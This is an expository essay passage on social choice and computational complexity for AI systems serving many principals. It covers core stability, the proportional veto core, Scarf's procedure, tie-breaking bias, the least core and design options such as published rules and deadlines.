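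A single agent is guaranteed only 1/n of its best possible utility, which is 20% with five agents and 2% with 50. This guarantee also depends on M, because a larger M brings the ratio between an agent's utilities under any two models closer to 1 and makes blocking harder.

For neural networks, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove only an approximate guarantee, and it covers only models close to the trained one. In a test with three agents and an image-recognition network, CoreFed raised the lowest utility from 0.25 under ordinary averaging to 1.63. The other two utilities fell slightly, from 3.25 to 3.17 and from 3.46 to 3.32. The test compared only these two models, so it does not rule out a third model that could block CoreFed's.

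For data exchange without competition, *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies* (2024) gives a local-search method for finding exchanges that are both fair and core-stable to within ε. For moderate accuracy, it places the problem in CLS, a subclass of PPAD, but membership in CLS does not provide a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Vetoes instead of exits

Alamdari and colleagues treat aligning an AI with several people as a problem of combining policies. The people share an environment, but each has their own reward function. The paper describes a policy by how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. These descriptions form a convex polytope, so the share of policies that a person likes less than a given one is a fraction of the polytope's volume.

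In the *proportional veto core*, a coalition S of the n principals blocks a policy if its members all prefer the same set of policies to it, and that set makes up at least 1 − |S|/n + ε of the volume of the policy space. For example, 60% of the principals can block a policy if slightly more than 40% of the alternatives are better for all of them.

Finding an unblocked policy is easy. The principals take turns deleting the policies they like least, each removing slightly less than 1/n of the total volume, and any policy that remains is in the veto core. Each turn requires a number of volume calculations proportional to log(1/ε), and a randomised algorithm can approximate volumes in polynomial time.

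Some more familiar rules are harder to compute. Finding the policy that is optimal for the largest number of people is NP-hard, even approximately. But there is always a policy that everyone prefers to at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies. In a simulation with five principals and five warehouses to inspect, maximising total reward almost ignored one principal. Maximising the lowest percentage of policies that any principal likes less than the chosen one gave everyone similar results, and the Gini index (0 under perfect equality) fell from 0.44 to 0.02. The comparison did not include the veto core.

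*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) applies the veto core to statements written by a language model. Since there may be infinitely many statements, the paper measures the size of a set by the probability that the model produces a statement in it. Its algorithm samples statements and asks participants which statement in a set they like least. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about 1/ε² samples and as many questions, and no algorithm can always use fewer.

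Giving each of n principals a veto requires ε below 1/n, so the number of queries grows with the number of principals. Ignoring constants and logarithms, five principals require more than 25 queries of each kind, and 50 require more than 2,500. Whether a minority can block a statement also depends on how often the model produces similar ones. If 1% of the model's statements insult a minority, even a small minority can block the insults. If half of them do, a minority of 10% can't, because it prefers only half of the possible statements to an insult.

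*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) changes the balance between minorities and majorities by letting s of n people veto a share s/(n − s) of the options, if they disapprove of those options. Among 50 people, ten can then veto 25% of the options instead of 20%, and 25 can veto every option they disapprove of.

These methods are fast partly because they ignore what a coalition could achieve on its own. Ten principals who could secure an excellent policy by leaving have the same veto power as ten who could secure nothing. Some principals may therefore still leave even if the chosen policy is in the veto core.

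Common training methods do not account for coalitions either. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers often fit a single reward score to many people's choices between pairs of answers. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this score ranks answers by their Borda count, the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative. This ranking favours broadly acceptable answers, but a group with a good alternative may still want to leave.

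### Five principals and fifty

Suppose any group of two, three or four principals can break away, and each such group has three policies to choose from. As in the listed form, balanced collections of these groups determine what all the principals can attain together.

| | 5 principals | 50 principals |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions of two to four | 25 | 251,125 |
| Utility vectors on the list | 75 | 753,375 |
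| Ratings needed from each principal | 42 | 58,947 |
| Sets to try in an exhaustive search | 24,040,016 | about 10²²⁹ |

With five principals, the AI can ask for every rating and, at a million sets per second, try all the sets in 24 seconds. It can also use an agreed objective to choose among the core points.

With 50 principals, collecting the ratings is an obstacle before the search begins. At ten seconds per rating, each principal would spend 164 hours, or about four working weeks. The AI could predict the ratings instead, but a wrong prediction might make it miss a coalition that wants to leave.

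Once the list exists, a computer can scan it for blocking coalitions in about a second. Scarf's procedure might also finish quickly. The longest run Song and colleagues saw with 27 agents took 1,434 pivots. Each pivot here involves about 38 million matrix entries, so even at a second per pivot, that many would take 24 minutes, but this case might not need a similar number. If coalitions of any size could leave, there would be about 10¹⁵ of them, too many to list.

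### Would a more capable AI simply find the point?

A more capable AI might discover a polynomial-time algorithm for finding core points. That would also yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD, which would break the cryptographic assumptions discussed earlier. AI systems have recently refuted one standard hardness assumption, so such a discovery is possible, but the algorithm may not exist, however capable the AI is. Without one, faster hardware would raise the limit on the number of principals but not remove it. On a computer a million times faster than today's, the exhaustive search for 50 principals would still take as long as about 10²²³ steps take now.

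Capability helps more if the preferences have structure the AI can exploit. Tang and colleagues prove that a core exchange exists, and their proof suggests a way to find one, but that method requires solving an optimisation problem that they show is hard even to approximate. They therefore tried a simple heuristic that starts with all firms and repeatedly removes the least accurate one. With 12 firms, it found a core exchange in all 30 markets based on housing data and in 89% of 200 random markets. It took less than 0.015 seconds even with 30 firms.

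The heuristic's success was measured only with 12 firms, which can form 4,095 coalitions. With 50 firms, the heuristic might be as fast, but checking its answer by listing every coalition would be impractical. An AI may therefore often find a stable policy without being able to show that it is stable.

### If the AI fails, can the principals still find a breakaway?

In the listed form, the difficulty of the AI's problem does not make it hard for the principals to find an objection. The AI has to find a policy that no coalition blocks, whereas the principals only have to find one coalition that blocks the proposed policy. If the proposal is not in the core, the principals can find such a coalition by scanning the list once, however long the AI searched.

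The argument is stronger when a formula describes the coalitions, because checking for a blocking coalition can then be intractable. Munagala, Shen and Wang (2022), in *Auditing for Core Stability in Participatory Budgeting*, study committee elections of the kind described earlier. They seek the smallest fraction such that some coalition, given only that fraction of its share of the seats, could choose a committee that all its members prefer. Estimating this fraction to within a factor of about 1.37 is NP-hard. Deciding whether any coalition can block is NP-hard even if each voter approves at most six candidates and each candidate has at most two supporters.

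But this hardness protects a proposal only in the worst case. Munagala and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates the fraction to within a logarithmic factor. In the Chicago bus study, an ordinary solver found blocking coalitions within minutes. Principals may also know which others share their complaints, and they can use AI systems of their own, so a proposal that survives only because nobody has found a blocking coalition may not last.

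### Does guaranteed existence justify a mandate to deliver?

A contract or law might require the AI to deliver a core point because Scarf's theorem guarantees that one exists. But the theorem puts no limit on how long the search will take, and in the Chicago study the search stopped before reaching the core for either goal.

A mandate therefore needs a deadline and a fallback. If the fallback is the current policy, principals who like that policy gain from a long search, and they could prolong it by withholding ratings or disputing the list of coalitions. A fallback that the AI can compute quickly, such as a policy in the veto core, reduces this risk but does not ensure that everyone stays.

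If the game has a compact description, delivering a *checked* core point is even harder, because the AI may be unable to prove that it has found one. Its mandate would then have to allow a weaker certificate or an approximation.

### Who gains from the choice of algorithm?

Which core point the AI finds can depend on the details of its search. Suppose two principals can adopt one of three joint policies, with payoffs (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), and each gets 0 alone. All three policies are in the core.

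Scarf's procedure has to break a tie, because both entries of b are 1. If we change b to (1, 1.1), the search ends at (3, 1) after one pivot. If we change it to (1.1, 1), the search passes through (2, 2) and ends at (1, 3). A technical change that looks harmless therefore determines which principal gets three times as much as the other.

The compromise (2, 2) can never be the result. Joint policies have identical columns in B, so a feasible basis can contain only one of them, along with the column of one principal alone. If (2, 2) is paired with principal 1's column, the row minima are (0, 2), and the policy worth (1, 3) exceeds both. If it is paired with principal 2's column, the minima are (2, 0), and the policy worth (3, 1) exceeds both. Faenza and colleagues found a similar bias in stable marriage, where the procedure always gives somebody their best stable partner.

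An operator who chose the tie-breaking rule after seeing the preferences could pick the winner and still truthfully report a core point. Publishing the rule before collecting preferences would prevent this. A coin flip between the two versions of b gives each principal an expected utility of 2, though one principal still ends up with 1.

Verifying that the AI followed the published rule may be difficult. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding any of the equilibria that the Lemke–Howson algorithm could return is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains both NP and PPAD. The result does not directly cover core points, but Scarf's procedure for finding them is closely related to Lemke–Howson. An auditor may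 therefore be able to confirm quickly that a point is in the core, but have to repeat a very long search to confirm that the rule selects it.

A more transparent approach would be to agree on an objective, such as maximizing the minimum utility, and look for the core point that best meets it. That search can be much harder than finding an arbitrary core point.

### Design options and their costs

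Dividing the 50 principals into five blocs of ten reduces the problem to the size in the table's first column. But each bloc then needs its own way of deciding what it wants, and the model leaves out coalitions that cut across blocs, such as a group of ten with two dissatisfied members from each. Munagala and colleagues note that the relevant groups are often unknown in advance, which is a reason to protect every subset.

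Another option is to restrict which coalitions count. Martínez Mori and Toriello suggest doing this where geography, regulation or social ties limit who can negotiate. Limiting the size of coalitions is not enough, but limiting their structure can help, as with the branching networks of Chandrasekaran and colleagues. However, the result is stable only if the excluded coalitions cannot form.

The operator can also make staying more attractive than leaving. Martínez Mori and Toriello mention subsidies for the whole group and penalties for leaving. With a large enough subsidy, everyone could get more than any coalition offers, and the search would become trivial. Penalties may cost the operator less, but they keep the group together by making the alternatives worse.

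An AI that uses an approximate core has to specify ε and what it measures. An ε of 0.05 might mean a small gain in utility, a twentieth of a principal's time or a twentieth of the possible policies. Chooi and colleagues define the *critical ε* of a statement as the smallest ε at which no coalition can block it. An AI could publish this number with each proposal so that principals can compare them. When all the alternatives are on a list and count equally, a computer can find the critical ε in polynomial time. A proposal with a low critical ε may still be far from any exact core point.

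For a listed game, the AI could publish the list, the proposed utilities and the weights of the balanced collection that supports them, so that anyone could check the proposal. This would reduce privacy, because anyone could see from the list what every principal wants. Dissatisfied principals could also see who their best partners would be. For committees with approval votes, Munagala and colleagues offer a polynomial-time test based on personal prices for the candidates. Every committee that passes is in the core, but the test may also reject committees that are in the core.

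If principals can pay one another, the AI can use the *least core*, which minimises the largest shortfall between what any coalition could produce alone and what it receives. Suppose three principals can produce 4 together and any pair can produce 3. The core is empty, but an equal division leaves each pair only 1/3 short, and no other division has a smaller maximum shortfall. *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the least core for sharing the proceeds of federated learning, and *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) uses it to pay the creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content.

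*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends the nucleolus, a refinement of the least core, when a system of independently owned agents has an empty core. It also warns that agents who can replace one another receive nothing when payments are based on bargaining power. In one example, the only core point gives the whole value to one of three agents, so a stable division can be very unequal.

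If the principals can't pay each other, they could accept a *maximal lottery*, a random choice of policy that no other policy beats by majority preference on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that linear programming can find one when the options are listed. But if 26 of 50 principals share a favourite policy, the lottery always selects it, and the other 24 may prefer to leave.

The AI might also avoid a single compromise by offering different policies to different groups. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that train several reward models or adapt to each user. This can remove the reason to break away if one group's policy has little effect on the others, as with the style of a chatbot's answers. It does not help when the groups must share one outcome, such as a budget or a bus timetable.

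With 50 principals and a usable list, the AI could reasonably run Scarf's procedure until a fixed deadline, using a tie-breaking rule published in advance. If the procedure finishes, anyone with the list can check the result. If it does not, the AI could propose a policy from the veto core and name any listed coalition that would still gain by leaving, so the principals can decide whether to negotiate further.
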